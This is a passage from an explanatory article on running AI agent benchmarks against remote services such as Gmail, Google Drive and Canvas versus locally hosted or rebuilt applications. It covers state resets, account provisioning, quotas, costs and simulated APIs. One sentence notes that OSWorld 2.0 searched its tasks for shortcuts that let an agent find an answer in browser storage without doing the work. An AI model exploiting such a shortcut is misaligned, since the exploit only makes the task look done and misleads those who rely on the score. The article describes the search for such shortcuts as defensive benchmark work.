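# Benchmarking AI agents on remote web services and on locally hosted applications

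## What an agent benchmark needs from the software it runs on

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate. The model reads an instruction, takes an action such as clicking a button or sending a message, receives the result, and repeats this until it stops. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring each attempt. Many of these tasks now require the agent to change something in the software, such as by sending mail, editing a spreadsheet, grading a course, or placing an order. Whoever runs the benchmark therefore has to supply a working inbox, shop, or other application for the agent to act on.

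A benchmark can test agents on remote services or local applications. A remote service is software that an outside company runs and that the agent reaches over the internet, such as Gmail, Notion or a live shopping site. A local application runs on machines that the testers control. The choice affects what the benchmark costs to run and how much people can trust its scores.

### One task from start to finish

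*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks. In one task, the agent acts as a teaching assistant and grades homework that students have emailed in as Python files. It has to find the submissions in the inbox, download the attachments, run each file in a terminal, and enter grades in Canvas, a system that universities use to manage courses. A correct file earns 10 points and any other file earns 0. If a student sent several versions, only the latest counts. Two files in the agent's working folder hold the homework requirements and the students' Canvas ID numbers.

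The homework must be in the inbox before the agent starts. The state of the software is everything it has stored that the agent or the scoring script can observe. In this task, that includes the messages, the attachments, the list of students and the grades. Every attempt should begin from the same initial state, with the submissions waiting and the homework ungraded. Li and colleagues write scripts that clear out old data and fill in the starting data, and 72 of their 108 tasks begin from a state prepared this way. The starting data also help to set the difficulty. Working on the only file in a folder is easier than having to pick the useful files out of ten first, even if the instructions are nearly the same.

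The agent then receives its instruction and starts work. In Toolathlon it acts mostly through tool calls. The model writes a function's name and the values to pass to it, and a program runs the function and returns the result as text. For the homework, a sensible agent would list the messages, fetch an attachment, run the file, look up the student's ID, write a grade, and repeat for the next student. Toolathlon's tasks take around 20 turns on average. Other benchmarks give the agent a browser and let it click and type as a person would.

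When the agent stops, a script or model called the evaluator decides whether it succeeded. For the homework task, the evaluator only needs to compare the final grades in Canvas with the correct ones, so the order in which the agent opened the emails doesn't matter. In another Toolathlon task, the agent had to fill a Notion page with a software team's work items. The evaluator compared the page with a reference spreadsheet and failed the run because the page had 91 rows instead of 116. Many benchmarks have a second language model judge the agent's actions, but Li and colleagues argue that applying fixed rules to the software's final state is more reliable and easier to reproduce.

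Finally, the testers have to reset Canvas, which means returning it to its initial state, because it now contains the first agent's grades. Without a reset, a second agent could pass by doing nothing if those grades are right, and would otherwise start with a half-marked course that nobody intended as part of the task.

### Looking something up and changing something

Not every task requires an agent to change stored data. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks for a set of working websites. For "When was the last time I bought shampoo", the agent only has to read an order history. "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke" is a state-changing task, meaning one that succeeds only if the agent alters stored data.

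Their formal description of the environment makes clear why the reset matters. They write S for the set of possible states and A for the set of actions, and they describe the software's behaviour with a transition function, T: S × A → S. In words, the current state and the agent's action together fix the next state. Call the initial state s₀ and the state after n actions sₙ. If the agent has only looked something up, sₙ matches s₀ in everything that bears on the task, and another attempt can begin at once. Success on a state-changing task requires that sₙ differ from s₀. Without a reset, the next attempt starts at sₙ, and that makes it a different task under the same name. (An agent may also change things by accident while looking something up, so careful testers may reset there too.)

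To score a look-up task, Zhou and colleagues compare the agent's answer with a stored one by requiring an exact match, checking for certain words, or asking a language model whether the two answers mean the same thing. For a state-changing task, they use a program that inspects the website's database or pages, for instance to see whether an order now exists. Testers who host the website can read its database directly, but with a remote service they can read only what the company's interface exposes.

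The right answer to a look-up task can change, and resetting the software doesn't prevent this. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) collected 643 tasks on live websites but could give a complete answer that would stay stable in the short term for only 22.3% of them. The rest were open-ended, had too many right answers to list, or depended on changing facts such as flight prices.

State-changing tasks are a minority of web tasks, even where researchers have deliberately sought them out. *WebHarbor* (2026) is a suite of 153 local reconstructions of real websites, designed to cover logins, bookings and purchases. A language model classified 35.6% of its 3,518 tasks as making a lasting change to stored data.

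### Containers, MCP servers and where the state sits

Local applications usually run in containers. A container is an isolated running copy of a program, with its own files. Identical containers start from a fixed package called an image. A University of Illinois course page describes an image as capturing the state that each container should have when first set up, which is close to the definition of an initial state. Testers can start many containers from one image, and changing the files in one does not affect the others, according to a guide from the publisher Manning. If a container holds a shop and its whole database, testers can reset the shop by deleting the container and starting another from the same image.

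Removing a container resets only the state stored inside it. Toolathlon runs every task in a separate container, but some of its tasks use Google Sheets. Edits to a Google Sheet are stored on Google's servers and remain after the container is removed.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can similarly be mistaken for the application it connects to. The protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting language models to applications. An MCP server is a program that lets an agent call an application's functions as tools, such as one for searching messages and another for sending them. The protocol's documentation allows the server to be a local process or a remote service. An MCP server running on a tester's laptop can forward every call to a calendar that Google hosts. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the protocol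 is stateless, meaning that each request carries everything needed to handle it. The emails and grades are stored in the application behind the server, so restarting the server does not return them to their original state.

Three properties of any benchmark depend on who controls the machine where the data are stored. The first is repeatability, the degree to which the same agent, given the same task next month, meets the same conditions. The second is how much time, money and labour it takes to restore the initial state. The third is realism, or how closely the software and its contents resemble what an agent would meet in actual use.

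Remote services are more realistic than locally hosted applications, and nobody has to build them, but their owners change them without notice and try to keep automated visitors out. Zhou and colleagues kept WebArena off live sites because CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots), unpredictable content edits and configuration changes would interfere with fair comparison over time. For WebVoyager, He and colleagues chose live sites despite the pop-ups, floating ads and constant updates, because a useful agent has to cope with them.

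Using live websites limited their benchmark, though. They had to leave out every website that required a login or a CAPTCHA, which excluded most of what people do in their own accounts. The pages were real, but the range of tasks was narrower than in real use. A locally hosted shop with a plausible order history can look less realistic and still allow a more realistic task. Any claim that live software is "more realistic" needs to specify whether it means the pages or the tasks.

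### When a failure is not the agent's

A benchmark score counts every failed attempt against the agent, even when something else caused the failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 23 runs, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the evaluator rejected the result. In the other 7, the task was broken. If that rate held elsewhere, an agent that scored 40% would have 60 failures per 100 tasks, and about 9 of them would not be its fault.

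The benchmarks had different faults. AssistantBench uses the open web, and 5 of its 23 audited failures came from broken tasks, with causes such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls. WebArena runs locally, and none of its 23 audited failures came from broken tasks, but in 5 of them the evaluator had rejected an acceptable result. OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks on virtual machines, had 2 broken tasks among 57 audited failures, one of which required the agent to report the battery percentage of a machine that had no battery data. These samples are small, and Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit can't measure how often an evaluator passes bad work. The pattern is still what one would expect, because local hosting protects tasks from outside disruptions but doesn't correct a badly written evaluator.

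Local software can also be broken from the start. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that brings many agent benchmarks into one framework, describes four tasks that every model failed. The tasks came from GAIA2, a benchmark built on simulated apps, and grading was supposed to begin after a simulated event. The event never happened because the code connecting GAIA2 to the framework never moved the simulation forward.

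*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a 0% pass rate over many trials as a warning about the task or its grading before drawing conclusions about the model. Leftover state is harder to notice than a fault that makes every trial fail. If one run leaves data that another run can see, the trials are no longer independent, and the damage may appear as a few odd failures or successes in an otherwise believable score.

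### From toy pages to office accounts

The earliest web benchmarks avoided most of these problems by keeping the software very simple. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had agents use a keyboard and mouse on two kinds of website. The first kind was MiniWoB, a collection that the survey *Personal LLM Agents* (2024) describes as self-made toy websites with predefined rewards. Tasks in its successor, MiniWoB++, range from clicking a button to filling in a form to book a flight, according to *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022). For the second kind, crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to find the answers on real websites, and the researchers stored the web traffic so that an approximate copy of each site could run offline.

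In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) used stored copies on a much larger scale, with 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. They counted an average of 1,135 elements per page, against 28 in MiniWoB++. The agent sees a saved page and predicts the next action in a sequence that a person recorded. The prediction is never carried out, so nothing needs to be reset, but the agent also can't take a different route to the same goal. Zhou and colleagues raised that objection in 2023, and Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnything*, still describe the same limit, that an agent on replayed pages can interact only with what somebody captured.

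WebArena replaced the saved pages with a working shop, discussion forum, code-hosting site and store-management system, all built from open-source programs and filled with data sampled from real sites. These were shipped in containers with scripts that restore a fixed initial state. The best agent based on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%. WebVoyager, which followed a few months later in January 2024, used 15 live websites and hosted nothing locally.

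In the experiments for *WebHarbor*, 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a live benchmark, were out of date because the websites had changed. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a later benchmark that covers 136 live sites.

Meanwhile, benchmarks of tool use were moving into office software. When Li and colleagues published Toolathlon in October 2025, they compared it with 14 other tool-use benchmarks, some of which ran on mock functions while others connected agents to real applications through MCP servers. Toolathlon itself covers 32 applications, including Google Calendar, Notion and the data platform Snowflake, and the best model at the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 38.6% of the tasks. An agent can't start using services like these until someone has set up an account. According to the documentation for the *Toolathlon* integration in EvalScope, a general testing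 package, people who host the benchmark themselves need to register the accounts and obtain the access tokens in addition to using the container image.

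## Accounts and starting data on remote services

Provisioning means creating the accounts, permissions, credentials and starting data that a task needs. Testers who host an application locally can do all of this with a script. On a remote service, they must go through the company's sign-up process and security checks, and they can add starting data only in the ways the company's interface allows.

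### Eight tasks that need Google Drive

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 desktop tasks, and 8 of them use Google Drive. According to OSWorld's *Google Account Guideline*, anyone who wants to run those eight has to complete these steps first:

1. Register a new, blank Google account without a recovery phone number or email address, ignore Google's security recommendations, and turn off two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password.
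2. Put the account's email address and password in a settings file, so that a script can log in to Chrome on the virtual machine as a person would.
3. Create a project in Google Cloud, Google's platform for developers, and switch on the Drive API, the interface through which programs read and change files in Drive.
4. Fill in a consent screen, the page on which an account holder agrees to give a program access, and add the new account to its list of test users.
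5. Create credentials for a desktop program, download them, and move them to the right OSWorld folder.
6. Start a Drive task, open the link that appears, and approve the access.

The password is for logging in the agent's browser, and OSWorld's scripts use the API credentials to put files in Drive and check them afterwards.

Approving the access produces a refresh token, a stored credential that lets a program keep using the account without asking again. While the project has the status "Testing", the token expires seven days after the approval, according to Google's *Manage App Audience*. OSWorld therefore tells testers to publish the app, which removes the time limit. A published app that Google hasn't verified can still gain only 100 new users over the project's lifetime if it asks for sensitive permissions, and nobody can reset that count. This cap doesn't affect a laboratory that uses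 one account, but it would be a problem if a benchmark's developers wanted to supply a single ready-made project to everyone who runs their tasks. In organisations that pay for Google Workspace, the business version of Google's office software, an administrator can mark the app as trusted. Google then lifts the seven-day limit for the organisation's own users, along with a separate limit of 100 test users.

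The guide also conflicts with a newer security rule. In May 2025, Google began requiring two-step verification for personal accounts that sign in to the Google Cloud console, where testers create the project. The rule doesn't cover Gmail or Drive, so a tester who has turned two-step verification off, as the guide instructs, can still use Drive but can't set up the project that OSWorld's scripts need. A second account with two-step verification on should be able to own the project and list the blank account as a test user, though the tester would then have to maintain both accounts.

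Even with a correct setup, Google may ask for a phone number and send a code to it when the virtual machine logs in from a new internet address or device. OSWorld advises testers to enter any number they can receive a code on, then restart the task. In other cases Google asks the account holder to verify their identity in some other way. The blank account has no recovery details to verify, so the only remedy is to reset the password from the device used to register the account, then update the settings file. OSWorld's maintainers suspect that frequent changes of address or device trigger these checks, and say they have no permanent solution. The problem is partly due to the setup itself, because leaving out the recovery details and the second login step makes the account easier for a script to use but gives the owner little means of proving that the account is theirs.

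Although a shared test account would spare everyone this work, OSWorld doesn't offer one because one person's reset could delete the files that another person's agent was working on.

Since July 2025, the maintainers have officially allowed testers to leave out the eight Drive tasks and report results on the other 361, even for the public leaderboard. They ask testers to state which version they ran. Leaving the tasks out has little effect on scores. An agent that completes 300 of the 361 tasks scores 83.1% without the Drive tasks and would score between 81.3% and 83.5% with them, depending on how many of the eight it completed. That difference could change the order of two closely matched agents, but it is too small to change an assessment of what either can do. The loss of coverage matters more, because the Drive tasks are the ones in which an agent works in a real Google account.

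### Does every sender need an account?

OSWorld needs only one Google account per tester. Li and colleagues wanted a much fuller workspace for Toolathlon, including a realistic inbox with hundreds of emails from many different senders. They decided against Gmail because each sender would need a Google account, which "would require registering hundreds of Google accounts for every benchmark user", and each user would have to reset the inbox before every run. They instead used Poste.io, an open-source mail server that runs in a container.

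A tester can fill a Gmail mailbox with messages from many senders without creating a Google account for each one. Gmail accepts mail from any provider, and the tester can also add messages without sending them. According to Google's *Method: users.messages.import*, a program with permission to use a mailbox can import a message directly into it. The tester writes the whole message, including the sender's name and address, and Gmail then scans and sorts it much as it would an ordinary delivery. The tester can tell Gmail never to mark the message as spam and to add any meeting invitation in it to the user's calendar. IMAP, an older protocol that mail programs use to read mailboxes, has a command called APPEND that also stores a message without sending it.

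Filling an inbox by importing messages is quick. Google limits a program's use of the Gmail API in quota units, counting 25 for each imported message and 100 for each sent one. Nylas, which sells email software to developers, reports that since May 2026 new projects have been allowed 6,000 units per minute for each user, enough to import 240 messages. An inbox with 300 messages from 300 senders would therefore take 75 seconds to fill and require only one Google account. Ten inboxes could fill in parallel at the same speed, because the limit for the whole project is 200 times the limit for one user.

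Gmail's SPF check tests whether a server has permission to send mail for the domain in the sender's address, but Gmail doesn't run it on imported messages. Google warns that importing might not work for some spam as a result, such as messages that forge a domain. A phishing attack imported for a security task might therefore look different from the same attack in a real inbox.

The rest of Li and colleagues' argument is sound. Each tester needs at least one private mailbox, for the same reason that OSWorld can't share its account, and somebody has to clear the mailbox between runs. Poste.io also avoids the expiring tokens and identity checks that come with a Google login. These reasons for hosting the mail locally apply even if testers don't need hundreds of accounts.

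### When other people do need accounts

Li and colleagues make the same argument about Canvas. They write that to simulate a course with tens of students, testers would have to register a real account for each student. The argument is much stronger for Canvas because enrolments, submissions and grades all belong to the student's account, and a teacher can't enter a grade for someone who isn't enrolled.

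Whether a person in a task needs an account depends on what they do in it. Someone who sent an email last week, or whose name appears in a spreadsheet of customers, can exist as text alone. So can a guest in a calendar invitation, unless the task requires the guest to accept the invitation.

Testers may also need accounts for the people the agent emails. In one Toolathlon task, the agent looks up overdue customer tickets in a Snowflake database and emails the managers and customers concerned. The names in the tickets can be invented, but the testers should control the email addresses, since an invented address may belong to a stranger. Controlling the addresses also lets them check delivery. An evaluator could read the agent's "Sent" folder without any further accounts, but that wouldn't confirm that anything arrived. Google's *Directory API*, which covers the management of Workspace users,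 allows each account 30 alternative addresses, so one account could receive mail for 31 people. If a customer has to answer during the task, a script can wait for the agent's message and then import a reply.

Shared documents usually require more than one account. Google Docs attaches each comment and edit to the account that made it, so a draft with realistic comments from five colleagues needs five accounts. Inviting people who have no Google account doesn't fully avoid this, because they receive visitor accounts when a Workspace user invites them to collaborate on Drive, as Google's *Add or update multiple users from a CSV file* explains.

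Li and colleagues host Canvas locally in a container. They still have to create dozens of student accounts, but a script can do this without a phone number, a paid licence or anyone's permission.

### How many accounts, and at what price

The number of accounts follows from a short formula:

accounts needed = identities per workspace × workspaces running at once

A workspace is everything one attempt at a task uses, and an identity is a person in that workspace who needs an account. Attempts that run one after another can reuse the same accounts after a reset, so the number of accounts needed depends on how many attempts run in parallel, not on how many tasks the benchmark has. Li and colleagues run ten attempts at once. The table applies the formula to their two examples, using 300 senders for the inbox and 30 students for the course.

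| Workspace | Accounts for one run | Accounts for ten parallel runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox in which every sender has an account | 301 | 3,010 |
| Inbox filled by importing messages | 1 | 10 |
| Course with 30 students and one teacher | 31 | 310 |

Testers could reduce the last figure to 40 accounts by enrolling the same 30 students in ten separate courses, each with its own teacher. This works only if the agent never does anything that shows up in a student's account. If ten agents each email the same student about a late essay, the evaluator has to work out which agent sent which message.

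An administrator can create 310 accounts quickly. Suppose the course ran on Google Workspace, with students handing in their homework as shared documents. The administrator could upload a spreadsheet of names, addresses and passwords, and Google accepts up to 150,000 users in one file. A program using the Directory API can create 10 users per second, so it would create all 310 in 31 seconds. Deleting them at 5 per second would take about a minute. But new users may have to wait up to 24 hours before they can use Google's services, so a tester can't count on making fresh accounts for each run. A tester who adds recovery phones to avoid login problems like OSWorld's also can't use one number for every account, because Google automatically blocks a recovery number that several users share.

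The price is a bigger obstacle than the labour. Google lists its cheapest business plan, Business Starter, at $8.40 per user per month without a contract, or $7.00 with a one-year commitment. At the monthly rate, 310 accounts would cost $2,604 a month, but Google limits its Business plans to 300 users. The tester would have to either run nine attempts at once, which takes 279 accounts and costs about $2,344 a month, or negotiate an Enterprise plan, which has no user limit and no published price. The 40 accounts in the shared-student version would cost $336 a month, and ten accounts with imported mail would cost $84. The expense of a remote workspace therefore depends far more on how many people need accounts than on how much data it holds.

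Parallel runs can hit a limit even when there are enough accounts, because Google also limits the project through which they connect. For Drive, Google allows 325,000 quota units per minute for each user but only 1,000,000 for the whole project, enough for just over three users at their individual limits. Ten agents connected through one project would have an average of 100,000 units each. Whether they would come near that depends on which operations they perform, since some use more units than others. Beyond the limit, Drive returns an error and the program has to wait and try again. If the benchmark's software doesn't handle the error, the agent may fail because the tool appears to be broken.

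A post on Google's developer forum, *OAuth2 refresh token expiration and Youtube API v3*, repeats Google's rule that an account can hold 100 refresh tokens for each set of app credentials. Once the account reaches that limit, creating another token cancels the oldest without warning. A benchmark that requested a new token at the start of every run could disable a long-running job that still depended on an early one. Reusing one stored token avoids this problem.

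A provider's terms of service may forbid accounts that fall within these quotas, so testers need to check each service's terms on automated use and on one person holding several accounts.

OSWorld's developers stopped relying on Google accounts in its June 2026 successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They built or installed 31 websites that testers host themselves, including a mail service called MailHub in place of Gmail, partly because real accounts build up different histories and websites use defences against bots. To prepare a task, a script loads the starting data from a file, and the browser identifies itself with a cookie, a small piece of text that it sends with each request. The website keeps separate data for each cookie value, so agents with different cookie values can use the same copy of MailHub without seeing each other's messages, and nobody has to register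 an account.

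## Three kinds of local substitute

Benchmark developers have replaced Gmail in at least three ways. Li and colleagues installed a real mail server, Poste.io. For *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025) built GoMail, a website that looks and works much like Gmail. For *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 29 functions that resemble Gmail's and work on a small store of test data.

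All three are local substitutes for Gmail that don't require a Google account. They differ in how much of the software is real and in who has to write it.

| Kind of substitute | What is real | What is imitated | Who writes the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source application in a container | The whole program, with its database, permissions and error messages | The users and their history, and often a better-known product | Its usual developers, while the testers only install and fill it |
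| Rebuilt website | At most some text and pictures from the original site | The pages, the program and the database | The benchmark's developers, often with a coding agent |
| Simulated API | At most the names of the functions and the format of requests and replies | Everything that happens after a request arrives | The benchmark's developers |

### Open-source applications in containers

To choose websites for WebArena, Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and sorted the sites into categories. They built a site for each of the four categories that stood out: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system. They then added a map, an encyclopedia and some smaller tools.

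| WebArena site | Software | Starting data |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Magento | About 90,000 products in more than 300 categories |
| Forum | Postmill | 127,390 posts in 95 communities, with 661,781 users |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories and more than 1,000 accounts |
| Store management | Magento's administration pages | The sample data from Magento's own guide |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States |
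| Encyclopedia | Kiwix | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

They chose the data from real sites with the tasks in mind. The forum includes communities for cities in the northeastern United States, so a task can require the agent to go from a forum post to the map. The GitLab repositories are mostly popular projects with many open issues, but about a fifth are obscure, because a real code-hosting site has both kinds.

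The agent also needs an account with a history, because otherwise a question like "When was the last time I bought shampoo" would have no answer. On the shopping site, it acts for a customer who has placed more than 35 orders in two years. On GitLab, it acts for someone who maintains several popular projects. In store management, it acts for an owner who can read and change everything.

All of this software is real, but people elsewhere sometimes use different software for the same job. GitLab is the closest match, because Zhou and colleagues installed essentially the program that runs the public GitLab site. Postmill resembles Reddit but is a separate program. Magento runs real shops, but Amazon doesn't use it.

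Later benchmarks show the same range. Li and colleagues could host Canvas itself because it is open source, but they had to use WooCommerce in place of Shopify. *MobileWorld* (2025), a benchmark of phone tasks, uses the chat program Mattermost in place of Slack. *DRBench* (2025), which tests agents on research using a fictional company's files and messages, combines Mattermost with a mail server and Nextcloud, a program for storing and sharing files.

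An existing application usually comes with web pages and an API that work on the same data. In *DRBench*, an agent can read Mattermost's messages through the API while a person opens the same channel in a browser to check the task. Developers who write their own substitute have to build each interface they need.

Even with a real application, the agent may work through a layer that the benchmark's developers wrote. Li and colleagues wrote their own MCP servers for Poste.io and WooCommerce and revised an existing one for Canvas. An agent that searches its mail in Toolathlon calls a benchmark function that passes the request to a real mail server. Sometimes the application itself needs changes. *MobileWorld*'s developers had to modify the Android app for Mastodon, a social network, because it required an encrypted connection that their local server didn't offer.

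### Filling an application with people and records

A newly installed application is empty, so testers must create its users and their data. In Toolathlon, one command starts all the local applications, and each has its own setup script. An option in the command makes Poste.io accept passwords over an unencrypted connection. This saves work on a private mail server but would be unsafe on a public one.

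A script can create users by writing directly to the application's database. cylab.be's *Bulk inserting users with preset passwords to Overleaf CE* explains how to do this for a self-hosted copy of Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. The script connects to the database, reads one existing user's record from the collection of users, and saves it as a template. For each new user, it copies the template, fills in the person's details and a password, and stores the result.

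This method is fast, but it skips the checks an application makes during normal sign-up. If the template contains a mistake, the script repeats it in every account. An application's own import tool is safer where one exists, and *MobileWorld* used Mattermost's to load its chat histories.

Some developers enter the data by hand. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) uses EspoCRM, a program for keeping customer records. The benchmark's developers filled EspoCRM through its administration pages so that each record's ID would match the one in the evaluator. If a client's ID changed from 14 to 15, the evaluator could look up the wrong client and fail an agent that had completed the task. The developers kept the resulting database, so they didn't have to re-enter the data for every run.

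The supply of suitable programs has limited how many applications these benchmarks cover. WebArena has only a handful of sites. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications in six categories: productivity, communication, analytics, business operations, design and media, and travel. Each application is modelled on a widely used service, such as Notion, Slack, Spotify, Figma or Airbnb. Some tasks depend on audio or video, and the agent has special actions for extracting information from them. The best agent tested used Gemini 3.1 Pro and completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps.

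"Self-hosted" refers only to where an application runs. Team chat has several mature open-source programs, but a ready-made marketplace for holiday rentals is harder to find. Garg and colleagues wrote their own, called Staynb.

### Rebuilt websites

A rebuilt website is a new program, with its own data, written to look and behave like a particular real site. REAL has 11 of these sites and 112 tasks. Besides GoMail and Staynb, the sites include Omnizon for Amazon, UDriver for Uber and NetworkIn for LinkedIn. Garg and colleagues kept all prices, availability, dates and messages fixed, and used AI-generated data where they needed it. They left out CAPTCHAs, and the agent starts logged in.

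REAL is partly remote and partly local. The developers host the pages on public web addresses so that testers don't have to install them. But each site keeps its state in the browser's local storage, a small area where a website can save data on the visitor's machine. When an agent places an order on Omnizon, the order exists only in that browser. The tester therefore controls the state but relies on the developers to keep the pages online and unchanged.

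Keeping the state in the browser also makes it easy to inspect. For a state-changing task, the evaluator compares the local storage before and after the attempt and requires every expected change to match exactly. But nothing leaves the browser, so an email sent from GoMail only changes a record there, and another user can't log in elsewhere and receive it.

Developers who rebuild a site can control events that a tester can't arrange on the original. In REAL, settings in the web address can slow a site down or cause a particular error, such as UDriver, its copy of Uber, failing to find a driver. To test an agent on the same error on the real Uber, a tester would have to keep requesting rides until one failed.

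*OSWorld 2.0* takes this control further. Its 31 websites include MailHub, banking, team chat, and portals for insurance claims and visa applications. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent must claim a work expense through an old-fashioned reimbursement portal. It must work out the correct amount from a messy set of receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and find missing employee details in an earlier report. During the task, a new email arrives that changes what the agent has to do.

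The task only makes sense if the receipts, emails and bank records describe the same purchase. The benchmark's developers therefore give each task a consistent user profile and check that names, dates and amounts agree across all the sites. They use or adapt real documents where they can, and invent records mainly for privacy or control. Testers couldn't prepare this task on real services, because a bank won't add an invented payment to a customer's history.

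A rebuilt site can also give agents shortcuts that the original doesn't have, such as finding the answer in the browser's storage without doing the task. *OSWorld 2.0* searched for such loopholes by reviewing tasks by hand, having coding agents write adversarial tests, and reading the records of trial runs.

### How volunteers built WebHarbor

WebHarbor is much larger, with 153 rebuilt sites. Rebuilding all of Amazon or YouTube would be infeasible, so *WebHarbor* uses tasks to determine how much of each site to build. Each task specifies the agent's starting page, the page where it should finish, the information it must be able to see, the actions it must take, and any lasting change to the data. A site must support everything its tasks require but can omit most of the rest.

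The developers started with WebVoyager's websites and tasks, then added all the sites in Online-Mind2Web. They didn't reuse Online-Mind2Web's tasks, because most only ask for information. For each new site, volunteers listed its main functions, a language model turned the list into possible tasks, and the volunteers revised them. Bookings and purchases account for 448 of the final 3,518 tasks.

A coding agent then built each site as follows:

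1. It explored the real website in a browser and recorded the pages, links, controls and appearance that the tasks involved.
2. It wrote a new website with a small local database. It downloaded the original images or found similar ones elsewhere.
3. It attempted each task on the new site until it reached something that didn't work, such as a missing page or a form that saved nothing.
4. It fixed the problem, returned the site to its starting data, and tried the whole task again. It repeated this until every task worked from beginning to end.

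The sites also include items that nearly fit a task's description. If a hotel site listed only the hotel the agent was supposed to book, the agent could succeed without comparing hotels.

A site could pass the coding agent's own tests and still have defects. In a pilot study of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing.

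Human reviewers caught many of these faults. They compared each site with the original, carried out every task themselves, and sent the coding agent a list of problems to fix. A typical site went through two or three rounds of one to two hours each, or roughly 300 to 900 hours of reviewing across 153 sites. In all, 57 people contributed over about five months.

Full automation is much cheaper. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent rebuild 149 sites from screenshots, mainly for training agents. On average, a site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60, including debugging and task writing. Four graduate students checked a sample of the sites and rated their appearance at 4.7 out of 5. Navigation and forms always worked, but login worked in 95% of cases, sign-up in 94%, filters in 88% and search in 81%.

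These figures look better than WebHarbor's pilot results, partly because they count faults per function rather than per site. If the faults occurred independently, at least one of the six functions would be broken on about 36% of sites (1 − 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.81 ≈ 0.36), compared with the 54% of WebHarbor's pilot sites that had broken or shallow interactions. WebHarbor's reviewers also looked for a wider range of problems. A broken search may matter little in training, where an agent can learn from thousands of other tasks, but in a benchmark it would cause failures that aren't the agent's fault.

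Human reviewers can't restore features that the developers chose not to build. WebHarbor replaces some features, such as interactive maps and live price tickers, with approximations or static images. The average site has 37 pages, which may be enough for the tasks written for it but might not support tasks written later.

### Simulated APIs

A simulated API accepts the same calls as a real service but stores its data in a simple local database. It has no web pages, so it suits agents that work through tool calls. For *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) wrote simulated versions of Google Calendar, Google Sheets, Canvas, email, WooCommerce and the data platforms BigQuery and Snowflake. They wanted to avoid account logins, limits on simultaneous use, and interfaces that change over time.

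The developers also wanted to control how much data the agent faced. One of their 15 basic tasks asks the agent to find its user's final exams in Canvas and email and list them in a spreadsheet. A program fills in templates for courses, announcements and messages, and the developers choose how many courses there are, how many exams appear only in emails, and how much irrelevant text surrounds them. Some courses have no exam, and the student is exempt from the exam in others.

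Zeng and colleagues measured the size of each starting state by counting the tokens, or short pieces of text, in everything the agent would need to read. They kept the instruction the same and created versions from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens long. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 96.0% of attempts at the smallest size and 14.7% at the largest. A real Canvas course can also hold a lot of text, but preparing seven sizes of every task, with five variations of each, is much easier when a program can write directly to a simple database.

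Panavas and colleagues built HANDBOOK.md to test whether agents follow long company policies. Its 65 tasks take place in ten fictional companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. They simulated Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, the project tracker Jira, and Shopify. Each simulated service loads its starting messages, events or orders from a file and records every change the agent makes.

In one task, the agent schedules exit interviews for three departing employees. The calendar begins with 283 events, and the evaluator requires exactly 286 at the end, with the right interviews at the right times. The mailbox must still contain only its original seven messages. An agent therefore fails if it books the interviews correctly but also sends an email nobody asked for.

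Microsoft's ThinkingBox sets its tasks in fictional organisations rather than imitating particular products. According to Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, it has 507 tasks across five organisations, including a travel company and an online bank. In one task, a traveller asks for a quiet hotel room, and the agent has to add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. The evaluator compares the final records with the expected ones, so an agent that only tells the traveller it has made the change will fail. Microsoft doesn't have to match anyone else's API, but it also can't check its tools against an original.

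### Is a matching format enough?

Li and colleagues object to this approach in general, arguing that simplified data structures "drastically reduce realism" and fail to reflect the complexity of real software. Zeng and colleagues reply that they checked by hand that their simulated servers offer the same tools as the original services and use the same request and reply formats. Zeng and both colleagues had also worked on Toolathlon, so they knew the objection well when they replaced its real Canvas and WooCommerce with simulations four months later.

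Their reply answers part of the objection. If the formats match, an agent can call the simulated service as it would the real one, and it has to read replies with the same structure. The data can also be complex, as the 256,000-token tasks show. But a format doesn't determine which messages a search should find, whether a user has permission to change a grade, or what else changes when someone cancels an order. A real application already includes those rules, but to simulate it, the benchmark's developers have to notice each one and write it again.

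For a stricter check, developers could load the same data into the real service and the simulation, send both the same long series of requests, and compare every reply and the final state. They would need a real account, but only while building the benchmark. The comparison would still cover only the requests they thought to try.

### One request on all three

Suppose an agent is told to "archive every invoice older than a month" in an inbox with 180 invoices, 140 of which are old enough. In Gmail, archiving a message removes it from the inbox but keeps it in the account.

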